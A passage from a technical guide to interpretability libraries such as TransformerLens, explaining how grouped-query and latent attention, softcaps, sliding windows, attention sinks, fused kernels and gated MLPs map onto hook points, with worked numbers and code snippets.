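OV_7 = W_V[7] @ attn.W_O[7]
```

### Why separate attention inputs raise an error

Version 2.11.0 added the error that stops scripts from using `use_attn_in` on models with shared key-value heads. The release notes don't give a reason, but a shape mismatch explains it. The option makes one copy of the residual stream per query head and uses the same copies for queries, keys and values, so Llama 3 8B would have 32 inputs for 8 key matrices.

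The recommended alternative, `use_split_qkv_input`, makes 32 copies of the input for the queries, 8 for the keys and 8 for the values. A researcher can then edit the query input of head 7 alone, but an edit to a key input still affects a whole group. The check tests only whether the configuration sets `n_key_value_heads`, so it also rejects a model with ungrouping on, even though the key projection then has 32 matrices to match the 32 inputs.

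TransformerBridge's code for fused matrices, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), resolves the mismatch differently. With Llama 3's head counts, it sends all 32 copies to the queries and also sends the first 8 to the keys and values. An edit to copy 3 would therefore change the query of head 3 and the keys and values of heads 12 to 15, while an edit to copy 20 would change only a query. The automated tests never ran this branch of the code.

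### Keys and values from a compressed vector

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the stored data in a different way. *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)* (McCormick, 2025) explains that DeepSeek introduced it in its V2 model. Every head has its own keys and values again, but the model stores only a short vector per token, called the latent, and rebuilds the keys and values from it.

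The following steps use the matrix names in vLLM's code. A "down" matrix first compresses the normalized stream at position $j$, and an RMSNorm rescales the result:

$$c_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\hat{x}_j W_{DKV})$$

Two "up" matrices per head then expand the latent into the value and most of the key:

$$v_j^h = c_j W_{UV}^h, \qquad k_j^{h,\,content} = c_j W_{UK}^h$$

The rest of the key comes straight from the stream. The model rotates this part for position, and all heads share it:

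$$k_j^{rot} = \hat{x}_j W_{KR}\, R_j^\top$$

The full key of head $h$ is $k_j^{h,\,content}$ followed by $k_j^{rot}$. The queries have a latent of their own and the same two parts, except that each head has its own rotated part. The dot product of query and key is therefore a sum:

$$q_i^h \cdot k_j^h = q_i^{h,\,content} \cdot k_j^{h,\,content} + q_i^{h,\,rot} \cdot k_j^{rot}$$

MaxText, a library for training language models, defaults to a latent of 512 numbers, keys with 128 unrotated and 64 rotated dimensions, and values with 128 dimensions. DeepSeek V3 has these sizes and 128 heads, so it stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 128 × (192 + 128) = 40,960 if it stored every key and value.

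The rotation applies to only part of the key so that the model can generate text without computing the rest. The first term of the dot product equals $q_i^{h,\,content} (W_{UK}^h)^\top c_j^\top$, so the code can multiply the query by $(W_{UK}^h)^\top$ once and compare the result directly with the stored latents. A rotation between the two matrices would vary with distance and prevent this shortcut. vLLM has one implementation that expands the keys and values for every head and another that works on the latents and moves less data. The 128 unrotated dimensions of each head's key therefore exist as activations only in the first, although both produce the same attention scores.

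Editing the latent can change the keys and values of several heads at once. Suppose the latent is a single number, 2 after its norm, and two heads have key weights 3 and −1 and value weights 1 and 4. The keys are then 6 and −2, and the values are 2 and 8. Changing the latent to 1 halves all four. No edit to the latent here can change one head's value without changing the other three numbers. In grouped-query attention, by contrast, the key and value are separate stored vectors, and an edit to either one affects only its own group.

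### Canonical names in a latent-attention model

TransformerBridge has a separate class for these models, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module*. The class calls Hugging Face's submodules one at a time and expands the keys and values for every head, so it can provide most of the usual hook points.

| Canonical item | In DeepSeek V3 |
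|---|---|
| hook_attn_scores, hook_pattern | Same meaning as in GPT-2 |
| hook_z | Same meaning, with 128 numbers per head |
| hook_v | Rebuilt from the latent |
| hook_k | Rebuilt from the latent, with the shared rotated part attached |
| hook_q | Rebuilt from the query latent, with its rotated part attached |
| hook_rot_q, hook_rot_k | Only the 64 rotated dimensions |
| hook_result | Output of the whole layer |
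| W_Q, W_K, W_V | Not available |
| hook_attn_in and the separate q, k and v inputs | Not available |

Two new hooks, `hook_q_latent` and `hook_kv_latent`, give access to the compressed vectors.

Several familiar names have new meanings here. `hook_q` comes before the rotation in Llama but after it in DeepSeek, so copying a DeepSeek query at `hook_q` from position 5 to position 9 also copies the rotation for position 5 in a third of its dimensions. In HookedTransformer, `hook_result` holds each head's output on a separate axis, but here it is an alias for the output of the whole attention layer. A script that takes `result[:, :, 7]` to get head 7 would instead get coordinate 7 of the stream update. A researcher can recover head 7's contribution by multiplying its $z$ by the matching 128 rows of the output projection, as in GPT-2.

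Editing one head's key at hook_k works like an ungrouped edit in Llama. The edit can make the rotated part of head 7's key differ from the other heads', although the model computes only one rotated part for all 128 heads.

The separate input hooks are missing because keys and values start from one joint projection. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, no single hook point represents the input that becomes the queries, keys and values.

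A researcher can still construct a substitute for the missing weights. Let γ be the scale of the latent's norm and $r_j$ its divisor at position $j$. Then

$$v_j^h = \frac{1}{r_j}\, \hat{x}_j \left( W_{DKV}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, W_{UV}^h \right)$$

The matrix in parentheses has the shape of an ordinary $W_V^h$, and multiplying it by $W_O^h$ gives an OV circuit. This circuit determines the exact direction the head writes for a given input, but the size of the output also depends on $r_j$, which varies from token to token. The same construction with $W_{UK}^h$ gives the matrix for the unrotated part of the key. In DeepSeek V3, whose residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, these key matrices alone would take 117 million numbers per layer for the 128 heads, while $W_{DKV}$ and the $W_{UK}$ matrices together have 12 million.

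For the unrotated part, the QK circuit is one fixed matrix, as in GPT-2, except for the divisors that normalize the two latents. The rotated part needs a separate matrix for each distance between tokens, as in Llama. Pairing its 64 coordinates incorrectly would change the attention scores without changing any tensor's shape.

At each token, the layer computes the values for all 128 heads from the same 512 numbers, so together the heads can read at most 512 of the stream's 7,168 dimensions as values. A probe may find a property outside those dimensions, but this layer's values can't carry it to another token.

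### Attention that varies between layers

Both designs so far use the same head structure in every layer, but some newer models don't. According to Overctrl's *release notes* (2026), Poolside's Laguna models vary the number of query heads between layers but keep the same shape of stored keys and values. For example, if one layer had 48 query heads and another had 64, and both had 8 key-value heads, query head 7 would use key-value head 1 in the first layer and key-value head 0 in the second. A configuration with a single `n_heads` value can't describe such a model.

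Other models mix types of attention. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 11 layers with latent attention and 34 with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Linear attention has no softmax, so a script that collects hook_pattern from every layer could find attention patterns in only 11 of the 45. DeepSeek's V4 models replace latent attention with a mixture of local and long-range attention, according to Overctrl's *release notes*, so an adapter written for V3's attention doesn't fit them.

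## Softcaps, sliding windows and other changes to attention scores

GPT-2 computes attention weights by dividing each query-key dot product by a constant, masking later positions and applying a softmax. Several later model families add steps to this calculation. These steps have few or no learned parameters, so a wrong cap or window rarely causes a shape error. Some mistakes also have no effect on short prompts.

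HookedTransformer runs the steps in a fixed order, and the configuration determines which ones apply. In TransformerLens's source code for attention, the order is:

1. Divide the dot product by `attn_scale`, which is √d_head by default.
2. Apply the softcap, if the model has one.
3. Add a position bias, if the model has one.
4. Replace the score of every key that the query may not attend to with minus infinity.
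5. Pass the scores through `hook_attn_scores`.
6. Apply the softmax, and replace any NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation) with zero.
7. Pass the weights through `hook_pattern`.

ALiBi models such as Bloom represent position with the bias in step 3. Each head subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token of distance between query and key. With eight heads, the amounts are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the first head, the score for a token ten positions back drops by 5, which divides its weight by $e^5$, or about 148. You can't reproduce Bloom's attention scores by multiplying the values at `hook_q` and `hook_k` and dividing by the scale, because that leaves out the bias.

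### Editing scores after the mask

Since the mask comes before `hook_attn_scores`, a researcher who reads that hook finds minus infinity wherever a query may not look. This affects edits. Suppose the aim is to make head 7 attend equally to all the tokens it can see, by giving them all a score of zero:

| Edit at hook_attn_scores | Result |
|---|---|
| `scores[:, 7] = 0` | The head also attends to later tokens, because the edit erases the mask |
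| `scores[:, 7] *= 0` | The head outputs zero at almost every position |
| `scores[:, 7].masked_fill_(scores[:, 7].isfinite(), 0)` | The head attends equally to the tokens it can see |

The second edit fails because minus infinity times zero is NaN. The softmax spreads the NaN to the whole row, and step 6 then turns the row into zeros. In a global layer without padding, only the last position is unaffected, since it has no later tokens to mask. Neither mistake raises an error.

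Infinite entries also make the mean of any row with a masked entry minus infinity, and the difference between two runs NaN at every masked position. Penzai's *ApplyAttentionMask* usually fills masked positions with a large finite negative number instead, as Hugging Face's early GPT-2 code did with −10,000. This avoids NaN, but the second edit would then erase the mask too. For a query with no permitted keys, such as a padding token, a finite fill value gives every key the same weight, while HookedTransformer gives every key a weight of zero.

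The two hooks give different results when used to stop a head from attending to a token. If a row of the pattern is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), setting the first score to minus infinity gives (0, 0.6, 0.4), because the softmax redistributes the weight. Setting the first entry to zero at `hook_pattern` gives (0, 0.3, 0.2).

### Softcaps

A softcap limits a score $s$ smoothly. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the formula

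$$s' = c \tanh(s / c)$$

where $c$ is the cap, 50 for attention scores in that model. The result always lies between −50 and 50. A score of 10 becomes 9.9, so small scores hardly change, but a score of 60 becomes 41.7.

The cap keeps the order of the scores but narrows the gaps between large ones. If a query has two keys with scores of 60 and 55, the softmax gives the first key 99.3% of the weight. The cap reduces the scores to 41.7 and 40.0, and the first key then gets 84%. A reimplementation that omitted the cap would therefore match the original in heads with small scores but focus too sharply in heads with large ones.

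Capping also means that a score is no longer the sum of separate contributions. Suppose one feature in the residual stream contributes 40 to a score of 60 and another contributes 20. Without a cap, removing the second feature would lower the score by 20. With the cap, the score falls from 41.7 to 33.2, a drop of 8.5. Removing only the first feature lowers it by 22.7, and the two drops add up to 31.2 rather than 41.7. Gradients don't recover these drops either. The slope of the cap at a score of 60 is 0.31, so a gradient estimate for the second feature is 6.1 rather than 8.5.

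The score before the cap still splits exactly, so a researcher can attribute that instead and apply the cap at the end. HookedTransformer has no hook between steps 1 and 2, but the value is easy to recompute. For head 7 of Gemma 2, in which two query heads share each key head:

```python
q = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_q"][0, :, 7]
k = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_k"][0, :, 7 // 2]
raw = q @ k.T / model.cfg.attn_scale
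capped = 50 * torch.tanh(raw / 50)
```

The last line matches `hook_attn_scores` wherever the mask allows attention. Recovering the uncapped scores from `hook_attn_scores` by inverting the cap is less reliable, because at 16-bit precision the capped value of a very large score can round to exactly 50, where the inverse is infinite.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 replaced the softcap with normalized queries and keys. Both methods disturb attribution. Normalization makes the parts of a query depend on each other before the dot product, while the softcap changes each score separately after it.

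TransformerBridge's attention class for rotary models handles softcaps. In TransformerLens's source code, the class for models with fused query, key and value matrices scales the attention scores and then masks them, without applying a softcap. This is correct for GPT-2, which has no softcap, but an adapter for a model with both a fused matrix and a softcap would need extra code.

Gemma 2 has a second cap, which applies to the final logits rather than the attention scores. Hugging Face's configuration calls the attention cap `attn_logit_softcapping`, set to 50, and the final cap `final_logit_softcapping`, set to 30. The final cap never changes which token is most likely, but it changes the probabilities. For example, it reduces logits of 25 and 20 to 20.5 and 17.5, shrinking the gap from 5 to 3. Studies that split the logits into contributions from heads and MLPs must use the values before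 this cap.

A converter can't assume that every cap has the same formula, either. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, caps the final logits with

$$\tilde{z} = 23\,\sigma\big((z + 5)/7.5\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The result lies between 0 and 23, and a logit of 0 becomes 15.2. A library with a single number for the cap and a built-in tanh would run this model and return the wrong probabilities.

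### Sliding windows

In a global attention layer, a query sees every position up to its own. In a local layer it sees only a window of recent ones. HookedTransformer lets a query at position $i$ attend to a key at position $j$ if

$$i - w < j \le i$$

where $w$ is the window size. With a window of 3, position 5 sees positions 3, 4 and 5, so the window includes the query's own position.

Most models with local layers mix them with global ones. The table's entries come from the reports on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Limite 1B, Raschka's comparison, and Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, which walks through the code for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025.

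| Model | Window | Order of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | Local and global in alternation |
| Gemma 3 | 1,024 | Five local, then one global |
| gpt-oss | 128 | One local, then one global |
| Limite 1B | 1,024 | Three local, then one global |

HookedTransformer uses one attention class for both local and global layers. When it builds a layer, it passes the class the setting "local" or "global", and the class stores the matching mask. In Gemma 3, the setting also selects the rotary base. Both kinds of layer have the same kinds of weights and the same hook names and tensor shapes, but in a local layer `hook_pattern` is zero outside the window.

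The class reads one `window_size` for the whole model, so it can't represent a model whose local layers have windows of different sizes. Other code stores a size for each layer and marks full attention with a special value, which is −1 in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.attention* and 0 in the gpt-oss code. If a converter passed either number to HookedTransformer for a layer marked "local", the rule above would exclude every key, including the query's own position. Step 6 would then set the whole pattern to zero without raising an error, and the layer would add only its output bias to the stream.

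Sliding windows make layers harder to compare. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the first token in gpt-oss spikes in alternate layers. The paper suggests that the windows may be the cause, because heads in local layers have less access to the first token. A researcher who saw only averages could mistake this effect for a difference in what the heads learned.

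Information can also travel further than the window over several layers. With a window of 3, position 5 can read from position 3, which may have read from position 1 in an earlier local layer. Position 1 can therefore influence position 5 even without direct attention between them.

### Mask errors that short prompts can't reveal

Definitions of window width differ by one position. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) defines a window of width $w$ as all positions from $i - w$ to $i + w$. If a causal mask removes the later positions, $w + 1$ remain, so with a width of 3, position 5 attends to positions 2 to 5. The gpt-oss code uses the same definition as HookedTransformer, but a developer has to check the definition for each model they port.

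Tests on ordinary prompts won't find the mistake, because with Gemma 2's window of 4,096, the two definitions give the same mask for any prompt of 4,096 tokens or fewer. They first differ at position 4,096, counting from zero, where one includes the first token and the other doesn't. Within 4,096 tokens, both masks also match a plain causal mask, so tests on such prompts can't show whether the library applies the window at all, or applies it in the right layers.

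Long prompts help only if the test is sensitive enough. The Gemma Team cut the window of the 9B model from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens after training, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 1.63 to 1.64. If removing three quarters of the window has so small an effect on average, one extra token would be invisible. Counting the scores that the mask leaves finite is more direct:

```python
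scores = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores"]
print(scores[0, 0, -1].isfinite().sum())
```

If block 0 is local and the prompt is longer than the window, the result should equal the window size. Another option is to load the original and standardized models with a tiny window, such as 3, and compare them on a short prompt. The window has to be set before HookedTransformer builds the model, because changing `cfg.window_size` later doesn't update the stored masks.

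### Attention sinks in gpt-oss

An ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even if no token is relevant to that head. MIT HAN Lab found that models put the unneeded attention on the first few tokens, which the lab calls attention sinks. Deleting those tokens to save memory made models fail badly on long conversations.

gpt-oss gives each query head a sink of its own, a learned number $\ell^h$ that adds a term to the denominator of the softmax:

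$$a_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}^h)}{\exp(\ell^h) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}^h)}$$

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Evan Miller's 2023 post *Attention is off by one*, which proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. Setting $\ell^h$ to zero has the same effect, so a loader needs to fill in missing sinks with minus infinity, not zero, to keep them from changing the attention scores.

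In the code, the sink is an extra column of scores. The softmax runs over all the columns, and the code then drops the extra one. If a query has two keys with scores of 2 and 1, and the sink's score is 2, the sink gets a weight of 0.42 and the keys get 0.42 and 0.16, so the visible pattern adds up to 0.58.

The sink has no value vector, so its only effect is to scale down the head's output. In the example, an ordinary softmax would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the sink multiplies both by 0.58. So each head can reduce its output when its scores are low. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that the sink stays available in local layers regardless of the window.

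Code that assumes a total of one can go wrong in several ways:

- A test that each row of the pattern sums to one fails on a correct model. nnterp runs such a check when it loads a model, and Dumas lists attention weights for gpt-oss as work in progress. A suitable test would include the sink's column in the sum.
- A script that rescales each row to one after an edit removes the sink's effect and makes the head's output too large.
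- Adding the same constant to all of a head's token scores has no effect in GPT-2. In gpt-oss it shifts weight from the sink to the tokens. Adding 1 in the example raises the visible total from 0.58 to 0.79.
- Folding value biases into the output bias is no longer exact. The head adds its value bias multiplied by the visible total, which varies from token to token. By default, gpt-oss does have value biases, according to Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation.

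The missing weight, one minus the sum of a row, is the share that went to the sink, and researchers can use it to find the tokens at which a head is mostly inactive. This sink doesn't do everything that first-token sinks do in other models, though. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token because a sink without a value can't add a constant vector to the residual stream.

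HookedTransformer's attention class has no sink term. TransformerBridge has an adapter for gpt-oss. Its general attention class also has an option, `maintain_native_attention`, that leaves Hugging Face's attention code untouched. TransformerLens recommends this option for models with custom attention such as sinks. The option preserves the attention calculation, but the library can't place hooks between the calculation's steps.

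### Why fused kernels hide the scores

The hooks for scores and patterns require eager attention, which computes each step as a separate tensor. Most software for running models instead uses a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that computes the averaged values directly from the queries, keys and values.

A fused kernel reads the keys in small blocks. For each query it keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the values multiplied by their exponentials. Take two keys with scores of 2 and 1 and values of 10 and 20, and suppose each key is its own block. After the first block, the totals are $e^2 = 7.4$ and 73.9. After the second, they are 10.1 and 128.3, and dividing gives the output, 12.7. Eager attention would reach the same result from the weights 0.73 and 0.27, but the kernel never computes these. It knows the full denominator only after the last block, when it has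 already discarded the earlier scores. (Real kernels also subtract a running maximum to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

A softcap fits into this scheme because it changes each score separately. A sink is harder to add. According to Hugging Face, gpt-oss can't use SDPA, PyTorch's standard attention function, because sinks need access to all the scores before the softmax. Another PyTorch routine, Flex Attention, returns the logarithm of the total along with the output, and Hugging Face's code uses it to apply the sink afterwards. In the example, with a sink of 2, the code multiplies the output by 10.1 / (10.1 + 7.4) = 0.58. The model then runs correctly without a tensor that holds its scores or pattern.

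The main drawback of eager attention is its memory use, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 query heads and two bytes per number, the scores of one layer take 64 MiB for 1,024 tokens and 4 GiB for 8,192. The pattern takes the same amount again. Storing the pattern of all 32 layers at the longer length would take 128 GiB. A researcher who needs only the last token's attention can avoid this by saving just that row inside the hook.

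Local layers waste most of this memory. With gpt-oss's window of 128 tokens and a prompt of 8,192, the mask leaves less than 2% of the scores, but eager code in the style of HookedTransformer computes every score before applying the mask. A fused kernel can skip blocks outside the window.

The loss of speed also depends on sequence length. *FlashBoB* (2026) compares a fused kernel with PyTorch's step-by-step version for computing second-order gradients on GPT-2 small with sliding windows. These gradients take more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The fused kernel's advantage in time and memory grew with length, but below 2,048 tokens any gain was within measurement noise. Many interpretability experiments use prompts of a few dozen tokens, where eager attention loses little speed.

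Libraries differ in when they use the slower, step-by-step attention computation. HookedTransformer always uses it. nnterp requires eager attention only if the user sets `enable_attention_probs=True`, so a study of the residual stream alone can keep the faster kernel. TransformerBridge uses eager attention for Gemma 2, although Hugging Face's default is SDPA. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma2 module* describes the two as mathematically equivalent, with small numerical differences. Its component tests switch the Hugging Face model to eager attention as well, so that differences between kernels aren't mistaken for errors in the adapter.

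## Gated MLPs

GPT-2's MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The MLPs in Llama, Qwen and Gemma have a third matrix and multiply two projections of the same input. If $\hat{x}$ is the MLP's input and $g$ the nonlinear function, the two designs are

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\hat{x}) = g(\hat{x} W_{in} + b_{in})\, W_{out} + b_{out}$$

$$\mathrm{GatedMLP}(\hat{x}) = \big(g(\hat{x} W_{gate}) \odot \hat{x} W_{in}\big)\, W_{out}$$

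The gated formula leaves out biases, which most of these models don't have.

A neuron is one of the d_mlp coordinates in the middle of the layer. Suppose a neuron's gate projection is 2, its linear projection is 3, and $g$ is SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, so the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. The layer multiplies the neuron's row of $W_{out}$ by 5.28 and adds the result to the layer's output.

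A gated MLP that uses SiLU is called SwiGLU, after Swish, another name for SiLU. One that uses GELU is called GeGLU. Shazeer (2020) introduced both in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which compared several designs in a model of T5's base size. The gated versions have three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut d_mlp from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. The table gives the prediction error (log-perplexity) on held-out text after full training.

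| Design | Middle of the layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{x}W_{in})$ | 1.677 |
| GELU | $\mathrm{GELU}(\hat{x}W_{in})$ | 1.679 |
| Bilinear | $\hat{x}W_{gate} \odot \hat{x}W_{in}$ | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(\hat{x}W_{gate}) \odot \hat{x}W_{in}$ | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | $\mathrm{GELU}(\hat{x}W_{gate}) \odot \hat{x}W_{in}$ | 1.633 |

The bilinear version's only nonlinearity is the multiplication, yet it achieves about two thirds of GeGLU's improvement over ReLU. The difference between SwiGLU and GeGLU is too small to mean much, since repeated shorter runs of a single design varied by at least as much. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood. PaLM, Llama and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive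 Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes, while Gemma uses GeGLU.

### W_in is a different matrix in Llama

The canonical form has names for all three matrices, and HookedTransformer has hooks for the two projections, the product and the layer's output.

| Part | Hugging Face's Llama | Canonical weight | Hook on the result | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | gate_proj | W_gate | mlp.hook_pre | 2 |
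| Linear projection | up_proj | W_in | mlp.hook_pre_linear | 3 |
| Product | Input to down_proj | none | mlp.hook_post | 5.28 |
| Output projection | down_proj | W_out | hook_mlp_out | |

In both GPT-2 and Llama, `hook_pre` holds the input to the nonlinear function, but GPT-2 computes it with `W_in` and Llama with `W_gate`. A script that multiplies the MLP's input by `W_in` to reproduce `hook_pre` therefore works on GPT-2, but on Llama it returns the linear branch, which has the same shape as `hook_pre`.

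The gate's value after SiLU, 1.76 in the example, has no hook of its own. A researcher can compute it from `hook_pre`:

```python
gate = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_pre"]
linear = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_pre_linear"]
post = torch.nn.functional.silu(gate) * linear
```

In Llama, the result matches `hook_post`.

The product is harder to access in Hugging Face's code because the multiplication is not a module. Lloyd made this point in an online comment about ROME, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. ROME needs the product, and a hook can reach it only because it happens to be the input of `down_proj`, which is a module. If several pieces of code used the product, a researcher would have to patch the input of each one.

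### Which branch hook_pre holds in TransformerBridge

TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face's modules, so it gets the product as Lloyd described, from the input to the output projection (`hook_post` is an alias for `out.hook_in`). What `hook_pre` refers to depends on which class the adapter uses for the MLP. The aliases below come from TransformerLens's reference for these classes, and the assignment of models to classes comes mostly from its adapter specification.

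| Class | Models | hook_pre | hook_pre_linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPBridge | GPT-2 | in.hook_out | none |
| GatedMLPBridge | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | gate.hook_out | in.hook_out |
| JointGateUpMLPBridge | Phi-3 | Gate half of a fused matrix | Linear half |
| MLPBridge, with gated_mlp set to True | Qwen2, Qwen3 | in.hook_out | none |

For Llama, `hook_pre` is the gate branch in both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge. TransformerLens's page on the bridge's structure maps `mlp.hook_pre` to `mlp.in.hook_out` without mentioning gated models. This mapping is correct for GPT-2, but in Llama `mlp.in` is `up_proj`, so a reader who followed the page would mistake the linear branch for the gate branch.

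Qwen2 and Qwen3 are a documented exception. Their MLPs are gated, and their adapters define gate, in and out modules but use the plain `MLPBridge`, whose aliases would make `hook_pre` the output of `up_proj`. For the example neuron, a script that reads `hook_pre` would get 2 in Llama and 3 in Qwen, and zeroing or patching it would affect a different branch in each family. The names `mlp.gate.hook_out` and `mlp.in.hook_out` avoid the problem because they refer to the same projections in both families.

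According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*, these inner hooks fire only with processed weights in compatibility mode, an optional mode that imitates HookedTransformer. Otherwise the bridge calls Hugging Face's whole MLP at once, and only the hooks on its input and output fire. An edit at `hook_post` would then have no effect.

### Neurons with two reading directions

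A GPT-2 neuron has one reading direction, its column of $W_{in}$, and one writing direction, its row of $W_{out}$. A gated neuron has two reading directions, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$. Its activation is

$$a = g(\hat{x} \cdot w_{gate})\,(\hat{x} \cdot w_{in})$$

and it adds $a\, w_{out}$ to the layer's output. That last step is the same as in GPT-2, so code that multiplies `hook_post` by `W_out` to get each neuron's contribution still works.

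The range of activations is different. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron either adds its writing direction or does almost nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract that direction strongly:

| Gate projection | Linear projection | Activation with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

Researchers often study a neuron by collecting the prompts on which its activation is highest. For a gated neuron, this finds only the positive cases, so they also need the prompts on which its activation is most negative.

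The last two rows come from the small negative values of SiLU, which researchers often treat as zero. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B for which these values matter. When the model already weakly predicts "again", for example after "once", the neuron's gate projection is slightly negative and its linear projection is positive. Its activation is therefore negative, which strengthens the prediction of "again". With ReLU in place of SiLU, the activation would be zero.

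Gerstner and Schütze compared the three weight vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. In most neurons, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are nearly perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still respond to related things. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron with these two reading directions responds most strongly when both entries are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and think it lets a neuron respond to a concept more precisely than a single direction would.

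They also found that neurons in early-middle layers tend to write a direction similar to $w_{in}$, while those in the last layers tend more to write its opposite. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 found the neurons that oppose their input mostly in early layers. The same script can calculate the cosine between `W_in` and `W_out` in both kinds of model, but part of the contrast may arise because `W_in` has a different role in each. In GPT-2, `W_in` determines whether the neuron is active, whereas in Llama, `W_gate` mostly determines that and `W_in` sets the sign and size of what the neuron writes.

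Some studies simplify the analysis by using only one of a neuron's two reading directions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons' weight vectors into parts that each relate to a small set of vocabulary tokens. On the input side, they analyzed $w_{gate}$ because the gate's activation is mostly positive, though their method also works on $w_{in}$. A description of $w_{gate}$ alone can explain when a neuron is active, but not whether it adds or subtracts $w_{out}$.

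Credit for an activation is also hard to divide between the branches. In the example neuron, setting either the gate projection or the linear projection to zero lowers the activation from 5.28 to 0, so the two effects add up to twice the activation. If a researcher holds the gate fixed, the activation is linear in $\hat{x}$ and splits exactly into contributions from earlier layers, but this leaves out those layers' effect on the gate.

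### Why the sign of an activation is arbitrary

Suppose a researcher reverses the signs of a neuron's $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    mlp = model.blocks[5].mlp
    mlp.W_in[:, 7] *= -1
    mlp.W_out[7] *= -1
```

In a HookedTransformer version of Llama, reversing the signs of neuron 7's linear input weights and output weights changes its linear projection from 3 to −3 and its activation from 5.28 to −5.28. The neuron then adds −5.28 times the reversed output direction, which is the same vector as before. The logits don't change for any prompt, so training didn't favor either version.

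A statement such as "this neuron is positive on French text" is therefore incomplete without the direction of $w_{out}$. Averages of `hook_post` over many neurons also depend on these arbitrary signs. The sign of the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is meaningful, since reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged. The same reversal flips the sign of the cosine between $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$, so that sign is arbitrary, and Gerstner and Schütze use only the absolute value. Reversing $w_{gate}$ would change more than the sign of the activation, because SiLU(2) is 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

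The size of an activation is as arbitrary as its sign, because doubling $w_{in}$ and halving $w_{out}$ doubles the activation without changing the model's output. A rule that counts a neuron as active when its activation is above 1 can therefore give different results for two models that compute the same function. Multiplying the absolute activation by the length of $w_{out}$ gives a measure that doesn't depend on sign or scale. To fix the signs, a researcher could flip both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ wherever $w_{in}$ has a negative cosine with $w_{gate}$, although this convention is fragile when $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$ are nearly perpendicular.

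GPT-2's neurons have neither freedom, because their only reading direction goes through GELU.

### Splitting a fused gate-and-up matrix

Phi-3 stores the gate and linear projections as one matrix, `gate_up_proj`. If d_mlp is 8,192, the matrix has 16,384 rows, of which the first 8,192 belong to the gate. A converter can split it in one line:

```python
W_gate, W_in = gate_up_proj.weight.T.chunk(2, dim=1)
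```

Some other implementations of gated MLPs put the linear half first. Both halves have the same shape, so a converter that swaps them raises no error, but the model then computes $\hat{x}W_{gate} \odot g(\hat{x}W_{in})$. The effect on one neuron depends on the signs:

| Gate projection | Linear projection | Correct activation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 5.72 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | −5.72 |
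| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −0.28 |

When both projections are clearly positive, SiLU changes its input little, so the two results are close. When the signs differ, a neuron that should be nearly off becomes strongly active, or the reverse. A developer who checks a few activations by hand should therefore include negative ones.

TransformerBridge handles these models with JointGateUpMLPBridge. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.joint_gate_up_mlp module*, the class splits the matrix into two linear layers and rebuilds the MLP's forward pass from them, so that each branch has its own hook. An adapter can supply its own splitting function if the order is different. Because the bridge computes this layer instead of Hugging Face, its own code must use the correct order and nonlinear function.

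candle-mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, instead has one MLP class with three layouts: plain, gated with separate matrices, and gated with a fused matrix. In the fused layout it multiplies first and splits the result, which gives the same two branches without changing the stored weights.

### Folding the norm into both reading matrices

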